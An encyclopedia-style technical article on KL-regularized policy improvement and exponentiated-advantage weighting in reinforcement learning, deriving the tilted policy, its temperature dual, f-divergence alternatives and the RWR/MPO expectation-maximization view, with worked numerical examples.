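# KL-regularized policy improvement and exponentiated-advantage weighting

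## Policies, advantages and weighted likelihood

KL-regularized policy improvement is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from numerical rewards. It starts from an existing way of behaving, raises the probability of decisions that earned more reward than usual, and penalizes moving away from the starting behavior. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The exact solution multiplies each old probability by an exponential of how good the decision was. A neural network can then learn that solution by ordinary supervised training on weighted examples. The method goes back at least to reward-weighted regression, which Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal published in 2007, and versions of it are now used to train language models.

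### A single decision

Suppose a language model receives a prompt and writes a response, which a grader scores. The prompt is the state s, the whole response is the action a, and the score is the reward r(s,a). The language model is the policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) treats this setting as a contextual bandit, a problem in which the agent acts once and its action does not affect the next state. A response may contain thousands of tokens (word fragments), but it can count as one action because its probability is the product of its token probabilities.

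The value of a state is the average reward a policy earns there, V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) r(s,a). The advantage of an action is its reward minus that average, A(s,a) = r(s,a) − V(s).

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a correct one with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0, and a policy μ gives the correct one 20% of the time. The value is 0.2, so the correct response has an advantage of 0.8 and the wrong one an advantage of −0.2. The average advantage under μ is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0, because advantages are deviations from μ's average reward. An advantage depends on the policy, so the same correct response would have an advantage of only 0.1 under a policy that answers correctly 90% of the time.

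The letter μ stands for the reference policy, which a new policy must stay close to. Depending on the method, it is the policy that produced the data, the current policy in a training loop, or a pretrained model.

A new policy π that gives the correct response 60% of the time has a value of 0.6, a gain of 0.4 over μ. Averaging μ's advantages over π's choices gives the same gain, 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.4. When there is a single decision, maximizing the average advantage is therefore equivalent to maximizing the average reward.

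### Many decisions

A robot or a game player acts repeatedly, and each action affects what happens next. The usual model is a Markov decision process. At step t the agent is in state s_t, takes action a_t, receives reward r_t and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over the run, Σ_t γ^t r_t, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

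The same definitions apply with the return in place of the reward. V_π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. Q_π(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. The advantage is the difference, A_π(s,a) = Q_π(s,a) − V_π(s).

One of Murphy's examples has three cells in a vertical line with a terminal cell at each end. Entering the bottom terminal cell gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and γ is 0.9. Under the policy that always moves down, the values of the three cells are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, from bottom to top. In the middle cell, moving up once and then following the policy has a value of 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, so moving up has an advantage of about −0.17. Moving down has an advantage of zero, even though it is the best move, because the policy already always moves down.

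A language model can also be described this way. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, each token is an action, and the reward is zero until the last token. Murphy gives both this description and one in which the whole response is a single action. The choice between them determines whether a method weights single tokens or whole responses.

The link between advantage and improvement survives the move to many steps. On average, the advantage under μ of the action at step t equals r_t + γV_μ(s_{t+1}) − V_μ(s_t). Discount these terms and add them up along a run, and every intermediate value cancels against its neighbor, which leaves the return of the run minus V_μ(s_0). Averaging over the runs of a new policy π gives

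J(π) − J(μ) = Σ_s d_π(s) Σ_a π(a|s) A_μ(s,a),

where J is the expected return from the start and d_π(s) is the discounted number of visits that π is expected to make to state s. A course note, *Performance Difference Lemma*, works through the recursion. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, call the left-hand side the expected improvement and build their method on it. The awkward part is d_π. It counts the visits of the new policy, which nobody has run yet.

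### KL divergence and its two orders

For two distributions p and q over the same actions,

KL(p‖q) = Σ_a p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)).

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over actions drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The order of the arguments matters because the average is taken over actions drawn from the first one.

The two policies from the example show the difference. The reference μ gives the correct and the wrong response probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8; the new policy π gives them 0.6 and 0.4. So π has tripled one probability and halved the other. With natural logarithms:

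- KL(π‖μ) = 0.6 log 3 + 0.4 log ½ ≈ 0.382
- KL(μ‖π) = 0.2 log ⅓ + 0.8 log 2 ≈ 0.335

The gap can be much larger. If π always gives the correct response, KL(π‖μ) is log 5, about 1.61, while KL(μ‖π) is infinite, because μ sometimes gives a response to which π assigns no probability. A limit on KL(π‖μ) therefore lets a new policy abandon an action that the reference takes, but not take one that the reference never takes, since the log-ratio for that action is infinite.

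### Training on weighted examples

Supervised training of a policy adjusts its parameters to make recorded actions as probable as possible. Given pairs (s,a) from some source, it maximizes the sum of log π_θ(a|s), where π_θ is the trainable model, or parametric policy, with parameters θ. This is called behavior cloning when a controller learns from demonstrations and supervised fine-tuning when a language model learns from example responses. Both amount to minimizing KL(μ‖π_θ), where μ is the policy that produced the examples, because this divergence is the average of log μ, which does not depend on θ, minus the average of log π_θ.

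Cloning copies everything the author does, including mistakes. Murphy describes a further weakness in long tasks, where a small error takes the learner into states that its examples do not cover and it makes another error.

Weighted likelihood multiplies each log-probability by a weight, so the objective becomes the sum of w(s,a) log π_θ(a|s). A whole-number weight w has the same effect as including the example w times. Suppose a log holds ten responses to the example prompt, two correct and eight wrong. Plain maximum likelihood leads to a policy that answers correctly 20% of the time. If each correct response gets a weight of 6 and each wrong one a weight of 1, the total weights are 12 and 8, so the best fit answers correctly 60% of the time. In general, a model flexible enough to match any distribution ends up with probabilities proportional to μ(a|s) w(s,a). Within a state, only the ratios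 of the weights affect this fit, but states with larger weights have more influence on training.

The procedure needs samples from μ but not μ's probabilities, which is convenient when the data come from people or from a mixture of old controllers. A policy gradient multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by the action's advantage, so a bad action gets a negative factor, which lowers its probability. Exponentiated-advantage weights, by contrast, are never negative, so a bad action loses probability only because other actions in the same state gain it.

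### Why stay near a reference policy

A learner could choose the best action in each state if it knew every advantage exactly, but in practice it has estimates, which are accurate only for behavior close to the behavior they were estimated from.

One reason is the d_π problem from the improvement formula. Counting the old policy's visits in place of the new one's works when the two policies reach similar states. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed an update that mixes a fraction α of a new policy into the old one. If the new policy has a positive average advantage over the states that the old one visits, a small enough α will raise the expected return, but switching fully to the new policy (α = 1) can lower it a lot. Let 𝔸 be that average advantage and R the largest possible reward, with returns rescaled to lie between 0 and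 R. Then α = (1 − γ)𝔸/4R guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/8R. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and 𝔸 = 0.1, this α mixes in only 0.025% of the new policy, for a guaranteed gain of 0.00125, so the theorem is more useful as a reason for caution than as a way to choose step sizes.

Later bounds cover any new policy, not only mixtures. They measure its distance from the old policy by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Murphy notes that a small KL divergence in either direction keeps total variation small, which is one reason to use KL as the limit.

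The other reason concerns actions and is most serious in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed log of past decisions and cannot try anything new. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lists health care, education and robotics as fields where trying things out is expensive or dangerous. Many offline methods fit Q(s,a) to the target r + γQ(s′,a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the new policy would take there. The log supplies r and s′ but may contain nothing about a′. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) observes that this objective can be expected to be accurate only when the new policy matches the one that collected the data, which defeats the purpose of learning a better one.

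Maximization makes the errors worse. If ten untried actions are all truly worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance, the highest estimate is +1 in all but about one case in a thousand. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore nearly always pick one whose value is overestimated. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same bias toward unfamiliar actions with erroneously high values. An online learner would correct the estimate after taking the action and getting no reward, but an offline learner can't try the action and carries the error back into the values of earlier states. According to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), the usual stabilizers from online learning, such as keeping two value estimates or a slowly changing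 copy of the network, reduce the overestimation only slightly.

Constraining the policy is still a standard remedy for distribution shift. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists it first, ahead of deliberately pessimistic value estimates. It also notes that most of the literature treats distribution shift as the whole offline problem, although logged data can also be affected by hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that influenced both the action and the outcome. Staying near the data does not remove their effect. In language-model training, the concern is instead that a model trained hard on a reward function can overfit it, and Murphy gives this as the usual reason for a KL penalty toward the pretrained model.

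A tight limit can rule out the best policy even when the log shows clearly which action is best. If the log comes from a policy that chose uniformly at random among 1,000 actions, for example, always taking the best one gives a KL divergence of log 1,000, about 6.9. Murphy mentions an alternative that only requires the new policy to choose actions found in the data, whatever their frequency. Prudencio and colleagues point out that in a state where every action gives zero reward, the constraint has no benefit but still uses some of the network's capacity. Choosing the limit therefore requires judging how good the value estimates are, and the choice will differ from one data set to the next.

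### From the limit to the weights

Peng and colleagues, Prudencio and colleagues, and Murphy all give essentially the same derivation, which starts by finding the policy π with the highest average advantage over the states that μ visits, subject to the average of KL(π‖μ) over those states being at most ε. The exact solution is the tilted policy, π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/β) / Z(s), where the temperature β is the Lagrange multiplier on the KL constraint and the normalizer Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. A neural network usually cannot represent π* exactly, so the next step is to find the parameters θ that minimize KL(π*‖π_θ). Averaging over π* is the same as averaging over μ with weights exp(A/β)/Z(s), and the data already come from μ, so the fit becomes weighted likelihood on logged examples. Peng and colleagues leave out Z(s), which gives each state-action pair the weight exp(A(s,a)/β).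 In the two-response example, a temperature of about 0.56 gives the correct response a weight of 4.19 and the wrong one a weight of 0.70, a ratio of 6 to 1, and the fitted policy answers correctly 60% of the time.

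## The best policy under a KL limit

### The derivation

Let d(s) be the share of μ's visits that go to state s. In symbols, the tilted policy is the solution of this problem:

maximize Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a|s) A(s,a).

The conditions are the KL limit and normalization in every state:

Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/μ(a|s)) ≤ ε,

Σ_a π(a|s) = 1 for every s.

Peng and colleagues begin with a separate KL limit in each state, then relax it to a limit on the average KL across states because they consider the state-by-state version intractable.

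Lagrange's method attaches a price to each condition and adds the priced conditions to the objective. With a price β on KL divergence and a price α_s on the normalization of state s, the Lagrangian is

L = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a|s) A(s,a) + β[ε − Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/μ(a|s))] + Σ_s α_s[1 − Σ_a π(a|s)].

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each π(a|s) is zero. Since the derivative of π log π is log π + 1, this means

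d(s)[A(s,a) − β log(π(a|s)/μ(a|s)) − β] − α_s = 0.

Dividing by βd(s) and rearranging gives

log π(a|s) = log μ(a|s) + A(s,a)/β − [1 + α_s/(βd(s))].

The term in square brackets is the same for every action in the state. After exponentiation it becomes a single constant factor, whose value follows from the condition that the probabilities sum to one:

π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/β) / Z(s), with Z(s) = Σ_b μ(b|s) exp(A(s,b)/β).

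The exponential is always positive, so the derivation needs no condition to rule out negative probabilities. The visit share d(s) cancels, so it can affect the policy only through β. Adding a constant to all the advantages in a state multiplies the numerator and Z(s) by the same factor, so Q-values or raw rewards give the same policy as advantages.

A zero derivative does not by itself prove a maximum, but an identity settles the matter. The formula for π* implies A(s,a) = β log(π*(a|s)/μ(a|s)) + β log Z(s). Averaging this over the actions of any policy π and subtracting β KL(π‖μ) gives, in each state,

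Σ_a π(a|s) A(s,a) − β KL(π‖μ) = β log Z(s) − β KL(π‖π*).

The left-hand side is the advantage minus a penalty for moving away from μ. The right-hand side is largest when π = π*, and any other policy is below this maximum by exactly β KL(π‖π*).

In *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Blondé, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet (2021) trace five offline methods to this kind of reduction, including Peng and colleagues' advantage-weighted regression (AWR). They call the constraint implicit because it does not appear in the loss these methods minimize.

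### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its expected reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.70, so the advantages are −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3.

With β = 1, the products μ exp(r) are 0.500, 0.815 and 1.478. They sum to 2.793, and dividing by this sum gives π* ≈ (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). The expected reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35. For every response, log(π*/μ) equals r − log 2.793, so the KL divergence is 1.35 − 1.03, or about 0.32.

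| β | π* | Expected reward | KL(π*‖μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.70 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.43, 0.31, 0.26) | 0.83 | 0.013 |
| 2 | (0.33, 0.32, 0.35) | 1.03 | 0.084 |
| 1 | (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | (0.04, 0.16, 0.80) | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | (0.00, 0.01, 0.99) | 1.99 | 1.55 |
| 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.00 | 1.61 |

As β → ∞, every exponent goes to zero, every weight goes to 1, and the policy approaches μ. As β → 0, the weight of the best response grows without bound relative to the others, so the probability of choosing it approaches 1. The KL divergence then approaches log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61, the upper limit for a tilted policy here.

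The middle response first gains probability and then loses it. Its reward of 1 is above the reference's average of 0.70, so a mild tilt raises its probability. Once the tilted policy's average reward passes 1, further tilting lowers its probability.

For large β, the gain in expected reward is approximately Var/β and the KL divergence is approximately Var/(2β²), where Var is the variance of the advantages under μ, here 0.61. At β = 5 these approximations give 0.122 and 0.012, and the true values are 0.127 and 0.013. Doubling a large β therefore halves the gain but cuts the divergence to a quarter, so the gain per unit of divergence is largest close to the reference.

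### From the limit to the temperature

Some methods set ε, and others set β directly, subtracting β KL(π‖μ) from the objective as a penalty. The two versions have the same solutions. Suppose π* is the tilted policy for some β, and ε is its KL divergence from μ. By the identity above, any policy within that limit has an average advantage of at most β log Z + βε, which is the average advantage of π*. So π* is also the best policy under the limit ε. Conversely, the divergence of the tilted policy in the example rises steadily from 0 to 1.61 as β falls from infinity to 0, so each limit between these values corresponds to exactly one β. A limit above 1.61 has no effect, and the best policy always takes the best response.

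To find the β that belongs to a given ε, substitute π* back into the Lagrangian. The result is the dual function, which for a single state is

g(β) = βε + β log Z(β).

With several states, log Z is the average of log Z(s) over μ's visits. For every β, g(β) is an upper bound on the average advantage of any policy within the limit, and its minimum is the advantage that the best such policy achieves. The derivative is

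g′(β) = ε − KL(π*‖μ),

so at the minimum the divergence equals the limit. The second derivative is the variance of the advantages under π*, divided by β³. It is never negative, so g is convex and a one-dimensional search will find the minimum. With ε = 0.323 in the example, g is 0.77 at β = 0.5, 0.65 at β = 1 and 0.81 at β = 2. The minimum is at β = 1, and 0.65 is the gain from 0.70 to 1.35. A tighter limit of 0.1 leads to β ≈ 1.83 and an expected reward of about 1.06.

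Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) minimize this dual in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* because rewards and KL divergences have no common scale, which makes a penalty coefficient hard to choose. Doubling all the rewards in the example while keeping β at 1 changes the policy to (0.04, 0.16, 0.80), which β = 0.5 gave before. With a fixed KL limit of 0.323, the policy stays at (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) and β rises to 2. Peng and colleagues nonetheless found a constant β effective and simpler.

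A limit on the average KL divergence gives a single β for all states, so when the tilt is mild, a state whose advantages have ten times the spread gets about a hundred times the divergence. This is sensible when the spread reflects real differences between actions. If the spread comes from noise in the estimates, the policy moves furthest in the states where the estimates are noisiest.

### Why the new policy is better

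Maximizing the penalized objective raises the return, but this needs proof because the objective averages over the states that μ visits, and π* may visit others. The proof uses the fact that μ's advantages average to zero under μ in every state.

Put π = μ into the identity. The left-hand side is zero, because μ has zero average advantage and zero divergence from itself, and so

log Z(s) = KL(μ‖π*) ≥ 0.

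Liu (2026), in *The Issue of Data Drifting in PPO*, reaches the same inequality, Z(s) ≥ 1, through Jensen's inequality, by which the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Now put π = π* into the identity. The regularized optimum equals β log Z(s), and moving the penalty to the other side gives

Σ_a π*(a|s) A(s,a) = β[KL(π*‖μ) + KL(μ‖π*)].

The average advantage of the tilted policy is β times the sum of the KL divergences between it and the original policy, taken in both directions. In the example with β = 1, the two divergences are 0.323 and 0.327, which add up to the average advantage of 0.65.

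The average advantage under π* is nonnegative in every state, including states that μ rarely visits. By the performance-difference lemma, the gain in return over μ is the sum of these averages, each weighted by π*'s discounted number of visits to the state. The averages and the visit counts are all nonnegative, so the gain is too. The return strictly improves if π* reaches some state where the actions that μ takes differ in advantage.

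The tilted policy's average advantage is nonnegative in every state, so Kakade and Langford's warning against switching fully to a new policy does not apply to it. Their warning concerns policies whose average advantage may be negative in some states.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues prove the guarantee in another way, which also shows improvement in each state. They consider an agent that follows π* for one step, incurs the KL penalty, and then returns to μ. Because of how π* is chosen, this agent does at least as well as μ from every state. Following π* for two steps, then three, and so on never lowers the agent's penalized value, so the penalized value of always following π* is at least μ's value. The true value is at least the penalized one because the penalty is never negative.

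Neither proof needs β to be large. With exact advantages, the policy performs at least as well as μ even as β → 0, when it takes the best action in every state. The KL limit therefore matters for improvement only when the advantages or the fitted model contain errors.

### What the guarantee assumes

The improvement proof and the optimality claim rest on several premises:

- A(s,a) is the exact advantage of μ itself, with μ followed after the action.
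- The agent acts with π*, and not with a network that approximates it.
- For optimality, μ's state visits are a good enough stand-in for the new policy's visits.
- For optimality, KL(π‖μ) is the right measure of distance.
- For training on weighted examples, the examples come from μ.

Peng and colleagues explicitly approximate the state-visit distribution d_π with d_μ, following earlier work on trust-region methods, which limit how far each update can move the policy. The approximation is accurate to first order.

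A two-step problem shows how large the error can be. In the starting state, an agent can stop for a reward of 0 or continue for a reward of −1. If it continues, it chooses between two doors with rewards of 10 and −10. The reference policy chooses uniformly at random at each step, and there is no discounting. Under the reference policy, continuing has an expected return of −1, so the advantages in the starting state are −0.5 for continuing and 0.5 for stopping. The doors have advantages of 10 and −10.

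With β = 1, the tilted policy almost always takes the good door, but it lowers the probability of continuing from 0.5 to 0.27. Its return is 0.27 × 9, or about 2.42, up from −0.5, for a gain of 2.92. The objective with the reference's visits predicts a gain of 5.23, because under those visits the agent reaches the doors half the time. The return improves, as the proof guarantees, but the policy has moved away from continuing, which is now the better first action. A second round, with advantages computed under the new policy, would correct this, since continuing is then worth about 9.

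Deshmukh, Chittepu and colleagues (2026), in *Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning*, test a similar trap. The optimal first action in their "risky corridor" brings an immediate penalty but a large later payoff, and its advantage under a uniform policy is −7. They weight each advantage by the product of the ratios π/μ over the last k decisions. Setting k = 1 gives the approximate objective. A window covering the whole episode gives the exact one, but the variance then grows exponentially with the horizon. Over 100 random seeds, AWR needed an average of 2.09 updates to reach 90% of the optimal return, compared with 1.38 for their method with k = 2 and 3.29 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. All the methods eventually came close to the optimum.

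The approximation seems to do less harm in their other experiments. On longer chains of the same kind, with four, five and six stages, their one-step version reached 90% of the optimum in 1.3, 5.7 and 1.6 updates, the full window in 1.2, 1.2 and 1.3, and PPO in 3.9, 5.4 and 9.4. On the four-stage and six-stage chains, k = 1 was therefore enough to get most of the advantage over PPO. On four classic control tasks, longer windows brought no consistent gain, and the clearest losses were on CartPole and LunarLander.

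Errors in the advantages are more dangerous because they can make the new policy worse than μ. Suppose a faulty grader scores the worst of the three responses 3 instead of 0. At β = 1 the tilted policy becomes (0.81, 0.07, 0.12), and the true expected reward falls from 0.70 to 0.31. In general, the true gain equals the estimated gain minus the increase in average error from μ to π*. Here the estimated gain is 0.55 and the average error rises by 0.94, so the true gain is −0.39.

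If the examples don't come from μ, the effect depends on the loss. Under weighted likelihood, the policy that generated the data is automatically the reference, so data from another source only change which policy the new one stays close to. Liu examines a loss that is an explicit function of the ratio π/μ, averaged over examples from some other distribution. The normalization term in the exponent then has a different weight for each action, and the solution usually gives too much probability to actions that are common in the data. If the examples in the three-response problem come from a source with probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the solution at β = 1 is about (0.09, 0.28, 0.63), while the correct one is (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). Liu removes this bias by learning a separate scale factor for each state, which handles the normalization.

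### Divergences other than KL

The exponential in the weights comes entirely from the choice of KL. Other measures of distance have the form Σ_a μ(a|s) f(π(a|s)/μ(a|s)), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. These are the f-divergences, and f(t) = t log t gives KL. With a general f, the same Lagrangian leads to

π(a|s)/μ(a|s) = (f′)⁻¹((A(s,a) − λ(s))/β),

where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse of the derivative of f, and λ(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), states the formula for references that give every action some probability and functions whose derivative is invertible and undefined at zero. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) extends it to functions without a barrier at zero, for which the ratio is clipped at zero.

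The usual alternative to KL is the chi-squared divergence. Its penalty is β/2 times the mean squared deviation of π/μ from 1, so f(t) = (t − 1)²/2 and f′(t) = t − 1. The weight is therefore 1 + (A − λ)/β, which is linear in the advantage, or zero where this formula is negative. If the formula is never negative, λ is zero because the advantages average to zero under μ.

In the three-response example with β = 1, the chi-squared weights are 0.3, 1.3 and 2.3. The resulting policy is (0.15, 0.39, 0.46), with an expected reward of 1.31, compared with 1.35 for KL. At β = 0.5, clipping sets the worst response's weight to zero and the policy is (0, 0.36, 0.64), while KL still gives that response 4% probability. At β = 0.2, the chi-squared policy always chooses the best response. Chi-squared is therefore more cautious than KL about rare responses, but it eliminates a common bad response sooner as β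 falls.

Conversely, integrating the inverse of any strictly increasing weighting function gives a matching f. *GeMPO* (2026) does this for diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise. A weighting rule invented for convenience is therefore usually the solution of some regularized problem, so having a derivation is not a reason to prefer the exponential. *GeMPO* also drops the condition that probabilities be nonnegative, which permits negative weights.

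Closed-form solutions become scarce, though. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) expands f-divergences into a series of higher-order analogues of the chi-squared divergence. Stopping the series at the second order gives the same clipped linear weight, but there is no analytic solution if the series continues past the fifth. KL still has a closed-form solution because its full series sums to a function with a simple inverse.

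The main argument against the exponential weight is that it responds too strongly to errors on rare actions. Suppose the reference gives a response a probability of one in a million, and a faulty grader scores it 20β above all the others. The exponential weight is e²⁰, about 485 million, so the tilted policy gives that response a probability of 99.8%. The linear weight is 21, which raises the response's probability to only about 0.002%.

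*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) develops this into a theory. If rewards range from 0 to R, a KL penalty allows the ratio π/μ to grow to about exp(R/β), while a penalty that includes chi-squared holds it to about 1 + R/β. The paper relates this ratio to how well a reward model's accuracy carries over from one policy to another. Let C(π) be the average of π/μ over actions drawn from π, which equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average absolute reward error under π is at most the square root of C(π) times the root-mean-square error under μ. Limiting chi-squared therefore limits how much the policy can amplify reward errors.

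A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small C. A policy that moves 1% of its probability to the one-in-a-million response has a KL divergence from μ of only about 0.08, but its C is about 101, so its error bound is about ten times the bound for μ.

Huang and colleagues' algorithm learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They prove that the number of pairs it needs to come within a given distance of any comparison policy grows with that policy's C alone. For methods with only a KL penalty, the number grows roughly with the largest C among all candidate policies. They also construct an example in which no choice of β lets the KL-based method match their algorithm.

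The guarantee from Huang and colleagues requires that the model be able to represent the regularized optimum. Their bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, which they attribute to the standard model of preferences. The best β depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance, and they say it is unclear how to choose it from data. Their algorithm keeps a KL term alongside the chi-squared one because the method must recover each response's reward from the ratio π/μ. Without the KL term, some responses would have a probability of exactly zero, and their rewards could not be recovered.

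KL's insensitivity to rare actions makes it risky, but it is useful when the reward is right. The penalty for giving half the probability to a correct one-in-a-million response is about 6.2β under KL and about 125,000β under chi-squared. The difference grows with sequence length. The KL divergence between two policies over a whole run is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, whereas C multiplies across steps when they are independent. If C is 1.1 for each token, it is almost 14,000 for a 100-token response.

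KL also makes the policy easier to compute. For every f, adding a constant to all the advantages in a state leaves the policy unchanged, because λ(s) absorbs it. But λ(s) comes out as a common factor only for the exponential, since exp((A − λ)/β) = exp(A/β) exp(−λ/β). The relative weights of two actions then depend only on their own advantages. When clipping occurs with chi-squared, the weight of one action depends on the others through λ(s), which the learner has to solve for in each state. *Offline Constrained RLHF* proves that the dual is strongly convex for KL, but notes that this does not automatically carry over to penalties that set some probabilities to exactly zero, because the dual can then be linear in places.

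Deshmukh and colleagues choose the chi-squared divergence because it is convex everywhere in the log-ratios they optimize over, y = log(π/μ). The expression for KL(π‖μ) stops being convex for an action once y falls below −2, where π gives the action about 14% of its reference probability. They call KL(π‖μ) the forward KL, while Abdolmaleki and colleagues call it the reverse KL, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. Every run of Deshmukh and colleagues' method uses chi-squared, and the methods they compare it with (AWR, TRPO and PPO) differ from it in more than the divergence. The results therefore do not settle whether linear or exponential weights work better.

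## RWR, REPS and MPO: alternating between a better distribution and a fitted policy

The tilted policy is a single step of improvement, because its advantages are computed for μ. To keep improving, a learner has to fit a trainable model to the tilted policy, collect new experience with that model, and start again with the model as the reference. Reward-weighted regression (RWR), relative entropy policy search (REPS) and maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO), three methods from robotics and control, repeat this cycle. RWR and MPO are derived differently, by treating the choice of actions as a statistical inference problem.

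### Assuming success and inferring the actions

In reinforcement learning, we usually look for the actions that will bring the most reward. In the inference version, we assume that the agent has succeeded and infer which actions it probably took. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trace this idea back at least to a 1997 paper by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton.

Let O = 1 stand for success, and let τ be a whole run of states and actions. The model assumes that success becomes exponentially more likely as the total reward of the run grows:

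p(O=1|τ) ∝ exp(Σ_t r_t/β).

A policy π produces each run with some probability p_π(τ), so its overall chance of success is the average of p(O=1|τ) over its runs. There are far too many runs to add up. Jensen's inequality supplies a lower bound that uses a second distribution over runs, q(τ), which can be any distribution:

log p_π(O=1) ≥ E_q[Σ_t r_t/β] − KL(q‖p_π) + constant.

Multiplying the right-hand side by β gives the expected reward under q minus β times the KL divergence from π, which is the previous section's penalized objective applied to whole runs. The two sides differ by the KL divergence between q and the distribution of runs given success.

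Expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for fitting statistical models with unobserved variables, raises such a bound in two alternating steps:

- The E-step holds π fixed and chooses q. The best q is the distribution of runs given success, which is proportional to p_π(τ) exp(Σ_t r_t/β).
- The M-step holds q fixed and chooses the parameters θ. Only the KL term depends on θ, and the environment's transition probabilities drop out of it. What remains is to maximize the average of Σ_t log π_θ(a_t|s_t) over runs from q, which is weighted likelihood.

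In the example with three responses, the rewards are 0, 1 and 2 and the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1, let the probability of success be exp(r − 2), so that the best response always succeeds. The responses with rewards 0 and 1 succeed 13.5% and 36.8% of the time, and the reference policy's overall chance of success is 37.8%. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities of the three responses given success are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, which are exactly their probabilities under the tilted policy.

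If the M-step fits this distribution perfectly, the chance of success rises to 66%. A second round starts from the new policy and gives (0.04, 0.16, 0.80), the same as a single tilt of the original reference with β = 0.5. With exact fits and fixed rewards, k rounds at temperature β equal one round at β/k. Each round penalizes KL divergence from the latest policy, so the original policy's influence gradually disappears and the policy converges to the best response.

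### Reward-weighted regression

Peters and Schaal (2007) introduced RWR for controlling robot arms in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*. The tasks specify how the hand should move, but the motors need a command for every joint. An arm with more joints than the task requires can make the same hand movement in infinitely many ways. The reward selects one by penalizing the squared deviation from a default behavior, such as a pull toward a rest posture. Formulas for the best command exist, but they require an accurate model of the robot, and small model errors can destabilize the controller. RWR learns the commands from samples, without such a model.

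Each command earns its reward immediately, so this is a problem with a single decision. Let c_i be the cost of sample i, that is, its negative reward. One round of RWR takes n samples from the current policy and does the following:

1. It gives each sample the weight w_i = exp(−c_i/β) / Σ_j exp(−c_j/β).
2. It fits the policy to the weighted samples. The policy is a Gaussian whose mean is linear in features of the state, so the fit is a weighted least-squares regression with an exact solution. The weighted squared error becomes the new variance, which sets the amount of exploration.
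3. It sets β to the weighted average cost, Σ_i w_i c_i.

The third step maximizes the same lower bound over β, without a KL limit. As the robot improves and its costs fall, β also falls, so the weights still separate good samples from mediocre ones. In a one-dimensional test problem, learning was about four times as fast with the adaptive temperature as with a fixed one.

The framework treats rewards as probabilities that do not yet sum to one, so they must be positive. A learner can shift bounded rewards above zero, but squared costs have no upper limit, so Peters and Schaal transform them with an exponential. They required the transformation to be monotonic and to have a constant integral, so that the optimal solution would stay the same. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) shows that these conditions do not guarantee this. Random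 rewards can change the optimal solution. Suppose a safe action always earns 1, and a risky one earns 2 with a probability of 40% and otherwise 0. The safe action has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.8, but with β = 1 its average weight is only 2.72, against 0.6 + 0.4 × 7.39 ≈ 3.56 for the risky one. Weighted training therefore moves probability to the risky action, and repeated rounds end with a policy that always takes it. The chance of success in the inference model has the same bias, since it is also an average of exponentials.

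Štrupl and colleagues avoid the problem by using the positive returns themselves as weights. The exact fit then multiplies each action's probability by Q(s,a)/V(s). Taking one action from the new policy and then following the old one raises the expected return by Var(Q)/V, with the variance taken over the old policy's actions. They prove that this version of RWR improves in every round and converges to a global optimum, provided the policy can represent any distribution.

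A practical drawback of linear weights is that the step size depends on the constant added to make the rewards positive. If the three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, adding 1 to each reward means that one round raises the expected reward by 0.36, while adding 10 means that it rises by only 0.06. Exponential weights give the same policy in both cases.

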